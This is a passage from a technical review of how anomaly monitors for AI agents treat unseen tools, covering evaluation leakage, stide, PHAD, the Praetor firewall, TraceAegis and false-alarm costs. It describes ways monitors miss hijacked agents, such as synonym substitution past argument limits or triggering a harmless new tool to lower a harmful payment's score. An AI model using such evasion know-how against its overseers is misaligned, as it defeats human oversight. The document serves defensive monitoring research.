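A detector can do well on new attacks and still fail on a new agent. King and colleagues also tested their detectors on 592 sessions from a different agent, which used another language model and simpler software. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to classify tabular data, had an AUROC of 0.874 on held-out attack families, slightly better than XGBoost. On the new agent, its AUROC was 0.662, while XGBoost's was 0.842.

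The researchers traced TabPFN's drop in performance on the new agent to the number of temporary files that a session touched. The original agent's software created temporary files in every session, but the count was zero in 57% of the new agent's sessions. No held-out attack family could have exposed this dependence, because every session in the original data had a count above zero. TabPFN's result on the new agent has a standard error of 0.172, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

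### When novelty gives the label away

A typical test of a benign-only monitor splits the harmless runs between training and testing and puts all the harmful runs in the test set. Any tool that occurs only in harmful runs is therefore unseen in training, and the harmless test runs contain almost no unseen tools. Because an unseen tool in such a test nearly always indicates harm, a monitor that flags everything new will appear to recognise attacks, although nobody has checked how it treats a harmless new tool.

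This problem is easy to see in log analysis. In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets Used for Evaluation*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) examined six public datasets that researchers use to compare detectors of unusual event sequences. They found that most of the anomalies do not show up mainly in the order of events, and that simple techniques are enough for high detection rates.

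Their code repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes a pure default-to-flag rule, which flags any event type absent from the training data and checks nothing else. The table shows its results on BGL, a supercomputer log, and HDFS, a distributed file system log. The rule classifies single events in BGL and sequences of events in HDFS.

| Log | Anomalies flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
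|---|---|---|
| BGL | 348,532 of 348,698 (99.95%) | 4,912 of 4,355,273 (0.11%) |
| HDFS | 6,065 of 16,838 (36.0%) | 95 of 552,640 (0.02%) |

The rule's only model of normal behaviour is a list of known event types, yet it has an F1 of 0.993 on BGL, which leaves more advanced detectors almost no room to do better. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021) found that the vast majority of anomalies in BGL and two other logs, Thunderbird and Spirit, are "template anomalies", in which the type of message is itself abnormal. These were the easiest anomalies for the five detectors it tested to find.

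Of the 33 event types in HDFS, 13 occur only in anomalous sequences. The new-type rule can flag a sequence that contains one of those 13, but most anomalous sequences consist of familiar events in unusual numbers. A method that compares how often each event type occurs in a sequence, ignoring order, flagged 99.0% of the HDFS anomalies and 0.25% of the harmless sequences.

The low rate of false alarms on BGL depends on how the harmless data were split. The training set is a random 1% of the harmless events, so it must lack many rare harmless types. A type that occurs 100 times in the log has a 37% chance of being absent from training (0.99¹⁰⁰). But common types are almost certain to be in the sample, so the missing types are rare and cause few false alarms.

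Suppose instead that a software upgrade had introduced new types of harmless event, and that these made up 5% of the normal events in the test. The rule would flag all of them, raising its false-positive rate from 0.11% to 5.1% and lowering its precision from 98.6% to 61%. This scenario is closer to a company installing a payment tool for its agents, and a random sample from one log can't reproduce it.

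### When the anomalies come from another source

The same confusion can arise when harmless and harmful runs come from different datasets, as in the SKYNET test described in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues took all 5,618 harmless runs from one collection, ETO. It covers household chores in the text game AlfWorld, science experiments in another text environment and purchases in a simulated web shop. All 808 anomalous runs came from three other benchmarks.

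Zhang and colleagues chose independently released benchmarks to avoid bias from designing the training and test data together. To guard against some shortcuts, they also removed text from the inputs to the graph-based detectors they compared with SKYNET and normalised the size of the graphs. But the inputs still included tool names, and different benchmarks tend to have different tools.

SKYNET's results by anomaly type give mixed evidence on whether it detects harm or an unfamiliar source. On AgentErrorBench, a benchmark of ordinary failures, SKYNET flagged every run in all 17 categories, which range from hallucinations to running out of steps. A detector that responds to something common to the whole benchmark would also flag them all. But AgentErrorBench includes tasks from AlfWorld and the web shop, so at least some of its runs take place in familiar settings.

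On ATBench, the detection rate ranged from 100% for malicious tool execution to 74% for instructions hidden in content the agent reads. All of these runs come from the same benchmark, so the source alone can't explain the variation, but differences between the tools used in each category might.

ATBench also contains 503 harmless runs that could help separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not use them in their test. SKYNET flagged 82.7% of the harmful ATBench runs. If it flagged the harmless ones at the same rate, it would raise 416 false alarms alongside its 411 correct ones, and its precision on ATBench would be 49.7% instead of the reported 98.8%. If it flagged only a few, that would be good evidence that it recognises more than the source. The published figures are compatible with either result.

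In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied a related setting and measured how much a prompt's source dataset can reveal about its label. He trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to recognise malicious prompts from 18 datasets. After he merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. A classifier could label every prompt in those eleven correctly just by recognising the dataset, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

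One of Fomin's classifiers had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. When he held out each dataset in turn and pooled the results, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Holding out the dataset also lowered accuracy by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mix harmless and malicious prompts, so the loss was not limited to datasets with a single label.

Fomin's classifiers trained on labelled attacks, so they could learn that prompts from a certain source are malicious. A benign-only monitor has no attacks to learn from, but it can learn what its benign training source looks like. If the test set's benign examples come from that source and its anomalies don't, the monitor can score well just by telling the sources apart.

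A held-out dataset that contains only attacks, like Advani's two outside collections, can't be used to measure a false-positive rate. A dataset with both attacks and benign runs is more useful, but a drop in performance could still come from the dataset's tools, its tasks or the way its creators recorded the runs.

### How harmful examples reach the threshold

Harmful examples can influence a benign-only monitor's results even if its model never trains on them. *Multi-Scale One-Class Recurrent Neural Networks for Discrete Event Sequence Anomaly Detection* (2020) keeps all anomalies out of the training set, then puts 30% of them in the validation set and 70% in the test set. A threshold chosen on such a validation set depends on the same kinds of anomalies that appear in the test. The log repository reports results for several of its detectors at the threshold with the highest F1 on labelled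 data, and LumiMAS's threshold came from a similar search.

The choice of threshold can make a large difference for unseen tools. Suppose the scores of harmless runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful runs with an unseen tool have the same spread but a mean of 1.5. The table compares a threshold that flags 1% of harmless runs with the threshold that gives the highest F1 on equal numbers of harmless and harmful runs.

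| How the builder sets the threshold | Threshold | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| From harmless runs only | 2.33 | 20% | 1% |
| Highest F1 on labelled runs | 0.45 | 85% | 33% |

The model and its scores are identical in both rows. The higher detection rate comes from knowing how harmful runs with this tool score, which the builder wouldn't know for a really new tool. It also brings 33 times as many false alarms, which would be obvious in practice but are less noticeable in an F1 score from a balanced test set.

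Other settings can carry the same information. In the earlier ten-tool example, a kernel density detector passed the all-zero payment when γ was 1 and flagged it when γ was 5. Harmless validation runs with familiar tools can't show which value is better, because the detector passes all ten known tools at both. If the validation set includes a few harmful payments, the builder will choose γ = 5, and the detector will catch the harmful payments in the test. If it includes harmless payments instead, the builder will choose γ = 1 and see fewer false alarms. In both cases, the builder has used examples of the supposedly unseen tool to choose how the monitor treats it.

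Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by setting SKYNET's threshold from the scores of harmless training runs. The thresholds for the six competing detectors were tuned on validation data to balance different errors. Differences in detection rates at those thresholds therefore partly reflect how the thresholds were set, so the researchers also published curves showing each detector's performance across all thresholds.

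### A test that withholds whole action types

A type-disjoint split addresses these problems if the test contains both harmless and harmful uses of the withheld tools. None of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited withheld every tool in the test set, but withholding a few at a time is enough to expose the failure. The procedure for a benign-only monitor could be:

1. Choose tools that occur in both harmless and harmful runs. If two tools do nearly the same thing, such as send_money and transfer_funds, withhold both.
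2. Remove every run that uses a withheld tool from the training and calibration data. Build the encoding's list of known tools from the runs that remain.
3. Fit the monitor, choose its settings and set its threshold using only the remaining harmless runs. Make no changes after this point.
4. Divide the test runs into four groups, according to whether they are harmless or harmful and whether they use a withheld tool.
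5. Report the tool coverage, the number of runs and the share flagged in each group.
6. Repeat the test with other withheld tools and several random seeds.

The second step is easy to get wrong because many programs build the list of tools from the whole dataset before splitting it, which gives the withheld tool its own column or embedding. In real use, the software would have to treat the tool as an unknown name, which can reverse the verdict, as in the ten-tool example.

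The builder also has to decide which situation to imitate. If the tool was always available but never used, its description should appear in the agent's prompt in every training run. If the tool is newly installed, the training runs should come from an agent that did not have it; deleting the runs that use it isn't enough, because installing the tool may also have changed the other runs.

Withholding send_money will probably also remove every invoice task from training, so the monitor may be reacting to the unfamiliar task. The builder can help measure this by training a second monitor on the same number of runs, including some harmless payments, and testing it on the same test runs. The difference between the two monitors' results shows the combined effect of the unfamiliar tool and task. The builder can then hide only the tool's name from the second monitor during testing, as Abbasi and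 colleagues did with their detectors, to see how much of the effect comes from the name.

The two groups with withheld tools are the most informative. If the monitor flags nearly every run in both, it is flagging new tools by default, and if it flags almost none in either, it is passing them by default. If it flags a much higher share of the harmful group, it can distinguish harmful uses of a new tool from harmless ones. An encoding that records only the tool's name can't produce this gap in comparable runs, so the gap must come from other information, such as the arguments or the order of the calls.

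### A good AUROC with no detections

Runs that use a withheld tool need separate results from runs that don't. For example, imagine a test set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful runs, where 10% of each use a withheld tool, and two monitors that differ only in how they score the runs with that tool.

- Both monitors give familiar harmless runs scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both have a threshold of 0.99.
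- Of the 90 familiar harmful runs, both monitors give 72 a score of 2 and the other 18 a score of 0.9.
- The passing monitor gives every run with a withheld tool a score of 0.3, as can happen with an all-zero vector.
- The flagging monitor gives every run with a withheld tool a score of 3.

| Group | Runs | Flagged by the passing monitor | Flagged by the flagging monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, familiar tools | 900 | 9 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
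| Harmless, withheld tool | 100 | 0 (0%) | 100 (100%) |
| Harmful, familiar tools | 90 | 72 (80%) | 72 (80%) |
| Harmful, withheld tool | 10 | 0 (0%) | 10 (100%) |

The passing monitor has an overall AUROC of 0.916, although it misses every harmful run with a withheld tool. The overall figure is an average over all the harmful runs, weighted by the size of each group. A familiar harmful run scores higher than 98.2% of harmless runs on average. A harmful run with a withheld tool scores higher than only 32% of them, counting ties as half. Because the familiar group is nine times as large,

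AUROC = 0.9 × 0.982 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.916.

The monitor's other overall results also look good. It flags 72% of the harmful runs and 0.9% of the harmless ones, with a precision of 89%.

Changing which runs are in the test set can reverse the comparison between the two monitors.

| Runs with a withheld tool in the test set | AUROC, passing monitor | AUROC, flagging monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.980 |
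| Harmful ones only | 0.912 | 0.982 |
| Harmless and harmful ones | 0.916 | 0.889 |

The first row resembles a random split in which attackers use ordinary tools, and the monitors look identical. In the second row, novelty predicts the label, as it does on BGL, so the flagging monitor looks nearly perfect. In the third row, the flagging monitor's false alarms become visible, and the passing monitor has the higher AUROC even though it detects none of the harmful runs with a new tool.

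Tool coverage counts calls, so it should be reported with the number of runs that contain an unseen call. For example, if every run has 20 calls and 10% of runs include one call to a withheld tool, coverage is still 99.5%.

Ten harmful runs are also too few to establish that a monitor's flag rate is zero. A monitor that flags 25% of such runs would still miss all ten about 6% of the time. With 60 runs and no detections, a true rate above 5% is unlikely, provided the runs are independent. Runs that use the same withheld tool often aren't independent, because the monitor may give them all similar scores. If there are ten withheld tools, and the monitor flags every run for four of them and none for the other six, the average flag rate is 40%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, however many runs there are for each tool.

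## Designs that flag whatever is new

Some designers decide in advance how their monitors will treat new types of action, instead of finding out from a type-disjoint test. Their monitors flag or refuse anything that isn't on a list, which may come from an administrator who grants permissions or from a record of past behaviour. An administrator can permit payments before an agent has made any, whereas a monitor that relies on past behaviour will flag or refuse the agent's first payment if the record contains no payments.

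### Permission and past use

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for designing secure systems. A system that follows this principle refuses access unless a rule explicitly grants it. The reason is that mistakes are then safer and easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to put someone on a list of permitted users, the system turns that person away, and the person complains. If the administrator instead keeps a list of forbidden users and forgets someone, an intruder gets in and perhaps nobody notices.

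Default-to-flag monitors rely on similar reasoning, but nobody with authority wrote their lists. The office assistant has always had permission to call send_money, so an access-control system with fail-safe defaults would allow the first payment. A monitor that refuses unseen types in effect withdraws any permission the agent hasn't used yet. This can be sensible under least privilege, another of the eight principles, which is to give a program only the access its job requires. Three months without a payment is some evidence that the assistant's job doesn't require payments.

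The comparison of mistakes favours refusal less when the monitor watches an agent, which may not complain about a refused call and may simply try another tool. Refusal can also do harm. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be a sufficient safe default now that computers control cars and planes. For agents, the obvious problem is emergency tools, which rarely appear in benign runs. If the assistant has just paid the wrong account and calls cancel_payment for the first time, refusing the call makes the loss harder to reverse, while raising an alarm and letting the call proceed avoids that problem.

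Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also includes an option between allowing and refusing access. A "prescript" is a rule that a user must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. For example, an employee might have to confirm the assistant's first payment.

### A profile of system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded a program's system calls during normal use and treated short patterns missing from the record as abnormal. They ignored the calls' arguments and timing. Each program had its own database of normal patterns, specific to its version, configuration and use. They chose programs that run with administrator rights because these can do the most damage and their behaviour is limited and fairly stable.

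The method is easiest to follow in stide's version, which stores whole windows. Suppose the office assistant's only benign run is search, read, read, summarise, search, read, save. A three-call window fits at five positions in this run, so the database contains five windows. The assistant then produces the same run with a payment in place of the summary.

| Window in the new run | In the benign database? |
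|---|---|
| search, read, read | Yes |
| read, read, send_money | No |
| read, send_money, search | No |
| send_money, search, read | No |
| search, read, save | Yes |

Three of the five windows are mismatches. Any window that contains an unseen tool must be a mismatch, whatever its other calls are.

The 1996 version instead stored pairs of calls and the distance between them. For example, it would record that a read can come two places after a search. The new run has 11 pairs at distances of one or two. The four that include send_money are unknown, so the mismatch rate is 36%.

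Pairs can miss a new combination of familiar calls. Suppose there are three benign runs:

- read, summarise, save
- search, summarise, send_email
- read, search, send_email

The agent then reads a file, summarises it and emails the summary. No benign run has this sequence, and the file may be private. But one benign run has a summary straight after a read, another has an email straight after a summary, and a third has an email two calls after a read, so the pair method finds no mismatch. Comparing whole windows of three calls does find one. Both methods flag a tool that never appears in the benign runs, because the database has no pairs or windows containing it.

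Forrest and colleagues tested their method mainly on sendmail. They sent 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs. In a plot of 10,000 calls, almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000. They then compared other activity with this database, and the table gives the results for windows of six calls.

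| Activity | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|
| Successful sunsendmailcp attack | 4.1% |
| Four successful versions of the syslog attack | 1.5–4.2% |
| Successful decode attack | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Accidental loop of forwarded mail | 1.8% |
| Ordinary runs of other programs | 4.8–32.1% |

The harmless programs differ from sendmail's profile more than any of the attacks. The command "ls", which lists the files in a folder, produces 8.9% mismatches, about 30 times the rate for the decode attack. The mismatch rate measures how unlike sendmail a program is, so each program needs its own profile. For the same reason, an old agent's monitor may rate a harmless new agent as much more unusual than a hijacked run of the old agent.

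The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms on new kinds of harmless mail. While building the database, the researchers added every mismatch they found in normal messages, so those messages no longer produced any once it was finished. They recognised that legitimate variations missing from the database would cause false positives, and proposed studying a mail server in regular use.

Some attacks involve no unusual system calls. Forrest and colleagues did not expect to detect an intruder who uses someone else's account, or one who takes a file just before a program restricts access to it. If the program continues normally, its sequence of system calls is also normal.

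### How window length affects detection

Tan and Maxion tested the case closest to an unseen tool. They generated 11 pairs of training and test streams, ranging from highly regular to completely random, and inserted a single symbol absent from training into each test stream. With a window of two, stide detected the foreign symbol every time and raised no false alarms. The regularity of the data made no difference because stide only checks whether a window is in its database. Tan and Maxion note that regularity affects some other detectors.

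Stide raised no false alarms in this test because the test streams contained no harmless new behaviour for it to flag. Only the inserted symbols were new.

Familiar symbols in a new order are harder to detect because the window must be long enough to span the new sequence. To flag the run that reads, summarises and emails a file, stide needs a window of three, since both pairs of neighbouring actions are familiar.

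A detector that uses probabilities can sometimes flag such a sequence with a shorter window. Suppose that in the training data, a save immediately follows 999 of 1,000 summaries and an email follows the other one. A model that uses only the previous call gives the email a probability of 0.1%, which may be low enough to raise an alarm. But it would give the same probability to a harmless email after a summary. If emails followed half the summaries, the model would flag neither the harmful email nor the harmless one.

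Stide treats every window containing an unseen symbol as a mismatch, but a mismatch doesn't necessarily raise an alarm, because stide's final output is the number of mismatches among the last 20 windows. With a window of six, a payment in the middle of a long run causes six mismatches, the first when the agent makes the payment and the sixth five calls later. If the alarm requires three mismatches, it comes two calls after the payment. If it requires seven, this payment alone never triggers it. A payment at the end of a run causes just one mismatch.

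Short runs are also a problem, because a run of five calls contains no complete window of six and a simple implementation would have nothing to compare. The benign clinic runs in *TraceAegis* average only 4.67 calls. An agent monitor needs to pad the ends of runs, use shorter windows or check each tool's name separately.

### PHAD's score for new values

In some fields, new values are so common that flagging them all equally would be useless. An office assistant may open unfamiliar files every day but use the same ten tools for months. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan addressed this problem in 2001 with PHAD, a detector that examines the header fields of network packets. It gives a known value a score of 0 and a new value a score of

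score = t × n / r,

where t is the time since the field last had a new value, n is the number of times the field was observed in training, and r is the number of distinct values in those observations. A packet's score is the sum over its fields.

Each of the r values was new once in training, so r/n roughly estimates how often the field produces a new value. Dividing by this rate gives a new value more weight in a stable field. The factor t gives it more weight after a quiet period, since new values often arrive in bursts.

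Suppose the assistant's training data contain 10,000 file operations, and the monitor applies the formula to the tool name and the file path. The last new tool appeared 20 days ago and the last new path two minutes ago.

| Field | Observations (n) | Distinct values (r) | n/r | Minutes since last new value (t) | Score of a new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 28,800 | 28,800,000 |
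| File path | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With the same t for both fields, a new tool would still score 500 times as high as a new path. A low score for a new path is reasonable for ordinary documents, but the first read of a password file also scores only 4, because the formula measures how often a field changes and not which new paths are dangerous.

The time factor can also hide a harmful call. If the agent uses a harmless new tool one minute before its first payment, t falls from 28,800 to 1 and the payment scores 1,000. An attacker who can provoke the harmless call could exploit this. A builder can avoid the problem by leaving out t for tool names, but the monitor will then give repeated high scores when an upgrade adds several tools at once.

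*Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Based on Packet Bytes* (Mahoney, 2002) describes a successor that looks at individual bytes in the first few packets of incoming requests and flags values that have not occurred for a long time. After training on one week of attack-free traffic, it detected 132 of 185 attacks in a public evaluation dataset from 1999, with 100 false alarms.

Mahoney and Chan later compared that dataset with real traffic and found that its simulated harmless traffic was too regular. Some fields had only a few values in the simulation but a large and growing number on a real network. An artificially small r raises the score of every new value, so some attacks may have stood out because of how the traffic was simulated. The harmless traffic also had too few new values to show how many false alarms the detector would raise elsewhere.

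### The closed-world objection

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a broader criticism in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why anomaly detection was so popular in network security research but so rare in working networks. One reason is that it relies on a closed-world assumption, that anything outside the benign examples is hostile. This is only safe if the examples cover all harmless behaviour, and network traffic varies too much for that, even within a single organisation. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things that don't belong.

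They also described a semantic gap between a detector's output and what its operator needs to know. When the office assistant makes its first payment, the detector can correctly flag the tool as new, but the operator needs to know whether the payment is a theft.

The usual reply is to flag new actions only where behaviour is narrow and stable, and Sommer and Paxson themselves recommended keeping a detector's scope narrow. Sendmail suits this rule because its code is fixed, including the places where it makes system calls. An agent is less predictable because a language model chooses each tool and a user may ask for something unexpected, so any stability must come from limits on its tasks.

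A builder can check this stability in the benign data. If the last 5,000 of 10,000 calls introduced no new tool, the rate of new tools in that period was probably below 0.06% per call, assuming the calls are independent. That would support the reply well during normal operation, though the check can't predict an upgrade. The semantic gap also remains. A new tool is more likely to be a sign of trouble in a narrow job because the agent has fewer legitimate reasons to use it, but a builder needs knowledge of the job to conclude this.

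### A firewall learned from benign runs

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies the rule to agents with structured workflows. Its firewall, Praetor, turns benign runs into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. Each state consists of the current tool and up to three tools before it. Each permitted move also has limits on the arguments. For example, numbers must fall within a slightly widened version of the range in the benign runs, and the embedding of a text must be close enough to the average of earlier ones.

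If the agent makes a call that doesn't match a permitted move and its limits, Praetor blocks the call before it runs and returns an error. An unseen tool has no permitted move from any state, so the firewall always blocks it. This result doesn't depend on a threshold or on how many earlier tools a state includes.

The amount of context does matter when familiar tools appear in a new order, as it does in stide. Dang tested attacks that began with three harmless calls. The attacks always succeeded when the states included only one earlier tool, succeeded 45% of the time with two, and never succeeded with three. Adding more context made the firewall too strict, and the share of benign tasks that failed because of a blocked call rose from 2.0% with three earlier tools to 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five.

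Praetor also treats some rare behaviour as new. It deletes states with fewer than three recorded onward moves, because limits on the arguments are unreliable when based on so few examples. A tool that occurs in only two benign runs could therefore be forbidden, just like one that never occurs. Taken literally, the rule would also delete the last call of every run, which has no onward move, so the program presumably treats endings differently.

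Across three structured scenarios, 2.2% of attacks succeeded against Praetor, compared with 79.0% without a firewall. In two scenarios that were more open-ended, the success rates against Praetor were 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent. The difference supports the view that the approach works best for narrow jobs.

Dang also reports the share of multi-step data theft attempts that Praetor blocked because the final tool was "absent from the vocabulary": 42% for a customer-service agent, 28% for a database administrator and 15% for an agent that automates an operating system. The other blocked attempts used known tools in the wrong context.

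These figures are weaker evidence about unseen types than they first appear. Dang defines the vocabulary as the agent's declared tools. If the missing tools were undeclared, a simple interface check would also have rejected them, and the result would not apply to a tool like send_money, which the agent is allowed to use but has never used. The paper is also inconsistent about which tools were missing. It gives read_db as an example for the customer-service agent, but reports that three of that agent's 142 permitted paths end in read_db.

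Abbasi and colleagues point out in their audit that Dang took the benign runs from one benchmark and the attacks from another. This adds to the doubt, since some tools may have been missing from the benign runs only because the two benchmarks have different tools.

To test harmless novelty, Dang replaced a random 20% of the agent's tools without updating the firewall. The share of benign tasks that failed rose to 24.0%. After people approved 350 new sequences, an estimated 8.75 hours of work, the firewall added them to its automaton and the failure rate fell to 3.8%.

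The 24.0% mostly reflects how many tasks needed a replaced tool, because the firewall blocks every call to one. If three of 15 tools are new and each task needs three different tools chosen at random, about 52% of tasks will need at least one new one. Dang's lower figure suggests that many tasks avoided the replaced tools, perhaps because those tools were rarely used or because tasks needed few tools. An agent that depends on its newest tool could have a much higher failure rate with the same firewall.

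Dang's test shows that approval restores most legitimate work, but it used only benign traffic, so there are no results for attacks that use the replacement tools before or after the update. The rule would stop these attacks before approval. Afterwards, the firewall would have to tell a genuine payment from a theft by its context and arguments, using limits learned from a few approved examples.

### What TraceAegis does with an unseen tool

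TraceAegis divides each run into smaller "execution units" before comparing it with past behaviour. It gives every tool a level based on its position in the benign runs. In a simplified version of the clinic example, two triage tools occupy the first two levels and the tools for individual departments share the third. If a patient needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the program makes two units, each with the triage tools and one department, so the order of the departments makes no difference.

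The monitor flags any run containing a unit that never occurred in the benign data. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether the details fit rules derived from earlier runs, for example whether the patient's symptoms match the recommended department.

A unit that contains an unseen tool can't have occurred before, so under the stated rule the monitor should flag it. However, the published algorithm needs every tool's level to divide the run, and it defines levels only for tools in benign runs. The paper doesn't specify what happens when a tool has no level. If the software assigned a default level, the monitor would still flag the unit as new, but if it skipped the tool, the remaining calls could form a familiar unit and pass.

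The experiments don't isolate this case. The test set has 150 "unseen and malicious" runs each for the clinic agent and a procurement agent. TraceAegis caught 140 to 143 of the clinic runs, depending on the language model, and all 150 procurement runs with every model. Some clinic attacks used file tools to search for sensitive files, and those tools may have been absent from the benign runs. But the results combine any such attacks with those that used familiar tools in a new order.

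A strict rule would flag every unseen unit, so either the seven to ten missed clinic attacks broke down into familiar units or the program did not apply the rule strictly. A separate test at a technology company caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences, but the example that the paper describes in detail has familiar stages in the wrong order, so it doesn't show how the program treats unseen units either.

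Abbasi and colleagues' audit lists no test of TraceAegis under any shift, so there is no evidence of how it treats a harmless new tool. Its false alarms vary greatly even on the ordinary clinic test, where the published precision and recall imply that it flagged between 10 and 108 of 300 harmless runs (3% to 36%), depending on the language model. Since the unit comparison is a fixed procedure, most of this variation probably comes from the rules that the language model writes and checks.

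### Explicit rules and learned scores

An explicit novelty rule is easy to verify. Anyone can send a call with an invented tool name and confirm that Praetor blocks it, and retraining on the same benign runs won't change the result. A high score from a learned model offers less assurance, because Abbasi and colleagues found that versions differing only in their random starting values can err in opposite directions on the same new tools. One successful test therefore doesn't show that the next version will also flag new tools.

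To make any learned monitor flag new tools by default, a builder can add a check that compares each tool name with those in the benign runs. The check should come before the encoding step, which may drop an unknown name or turn it into zeros. Its alarm should also bypass any averaging or count of mismatches. The statistical justification is the same as for a density level set with a reference that includes unused tools.

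A rule that flags unseen action types is only as precise as its list of types. Many agents have a general tool for running commands, and if benign runs use that tool, the rule would not flag a command that transfers money. A hostile tool server could also offer a payment tool under a familiar name such as read_file. Conversely, renaming send_email without changing what it does would set off a false alarm on every email.

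Limits on arguments can close part of this gap, but attackers can sometimes evade approximate limits. When Dang replaced words in malicious arguments with synonyms, 18% of 500 variants passed Praetor's check on text. The rate fell to 0.4% when sensitive arguments, such as file paths and database queries, had to exactly match a value from the benign runs. This result assumes that the builder had correctly listed every sensitive argument.

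This exact-match requirement applies the novelty rule to values instead of tools. It suits an agent that always sends reports to the same three addresses. But the office assistant in the PHAD example used 5,000 different file paths in 10,000 operations, and the requirement would stop it from opening any document it had not opened before.

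## What flagging every new type costs

The burden of flagging every new type of action depends mainly on how often benign runs contain one. A builder can estimate that frequency from benign runs alone, before the monitor raises any alarms.

### Estimating how often harmless runs do something new

The usual method is the Good-Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If a log of benign runs contains n calls, then

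chance that the next call is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / n,

where N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once in the log. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. Take one call out of the log and check whether its type still occurs among the others. If it doesn't, the call would have been new to a monitor trained on the rest. This happens only for types that occur once, so repeating the check for all n calls gives N₁ surprises in n trials.

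Suppose 30 types occur exactly once in 10,000 benign calls. The next harmless call then has a 0.3% chance of being of an unseen type, and the chance that a run of 50 calls contains at least one is

1 − 0.997⁵⁰ = 14%.

Fifty calls is a realistic session length. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, averaging 45.6 tool calls each.

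A default-to-flag monitor with this training data therefore has a false-positive rate of about 14%. A better model of normal behaviour can't reduce this rate, because the rule depends only on the call's type. The estimate, like a calibrated threshold, holds only while the agent's work and tools stay the same.

### When new types arrive together

The calculation treats calls as independent, but an agent that finds a use for a rare tool often calls it several times in a row. If every rare tool is called three times in the only run that uses it, no tool occurs exactly once, and the estimate is zero even though new tools keep appearing.

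*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows how large this error can be. It considers a "sticky" sequence that usually repeats its previous item and otherwise draws one at random. If the sequence repeats 90% of the time and there are far more possible types than calls, the Good-Turing estimate averages at most 10%, although unseen types hold at least 75% of the long-run probability. The paper corrects for this by leaving out a call's neighbours, as well as the call itself, before checking whether its type occurs elsewhere.

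When new types of call cluster within runs, fewer runs contain one. If 0.3% of calls are new, a 50-call run contains 0.15 new calls on average, whether or not they cluster. About 14% of runs contain at least one new call if these calls occur independently, but only about 5% do if they come in groups of three within a run.

Counting runs instead of calls avoids both problems. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study samples that can each contain several types, as runs do. Their estimate has the same form:

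expected number of unseen types in the next run ≈ types found in exactly one run / number of runs.

If the 10,000 calls come from 200 runs and 30 types occur in only one run each, the next run should contain 0.15 new types on average. A monitor that flags every new type would then flag at most about 15% of harmless runs, and fewer if some runs contain several new types.

Runs can also cluster by user. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is a set of 4,000 harmless actions by the coding agent Claude Code, drawn from 95,748 collected across 69 users. The five most active users account for 51% of the full 95,748. The dataset's documentation advises treating each user as a cluster and warns against quoting a single pooled figure as a monitor's false-positive rate. To estimate how often a new colleague's agent would trigger the rule, a builder could leave out one user at a time and count the action types that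 appear only in that user's runs.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

A false-positive rate of 14% might be tolerable if harmful runs were common. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when intrusions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Its example is a small hypothetical computer network that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20, it needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector catches only 70% of the intrusion records, the share of real alarms at the lower false-alarm rate falls from two thirds to 58%.

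For the new-type rule, suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is harmful and that 60% of harmful runs use an unseen type. Out of 100,000 runs, the rule flags 60 of the 100 harmful ones and about 13,986 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so

precision = 60 / (60 + 13,986) = 0.43%.

That is 233 false alarms for every real one, far more than Abbasi and colleagues found at their higher attack rate of 2%. If each review takes five minutes, a company with 1,000 runs a day would spend almost 12 hours a day reviewing alarms and catch about three harmful runs every five days.

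A run with a new type is about four times as likely to be harmful as an average run, but harmful runs are so rare that the probability is still small. For half of the alarms to be real, the rule could flag at most 0.06% of harmless runs. With 50 calls per run, no more than one type per 83,000 calls could occur exactly once.

### How expensive a miss must be

Low precision doesn't by itself make the rule a bad one, because a missed theft may cost far more than a review. Let p be the chance that a run with a new type is harmful, R the cost of reviewing a harmless run, and M the cost of missing a harmful one. If reviewers always recognise harm, flagging costs (1 − p)R on average and passing costs pM. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

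p > R / (R + M).

With p = 0.43%, flagging every new type is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 233 times as much as a review. If a review costs $5, a miss must cost at least about $1,165. A redirected payment of $10,000 would justify the rule, but a badly written summary would not. The cost of a miss varies between tools, so it may be worth flagging the assistant's first payment but not its first look at a calendar.

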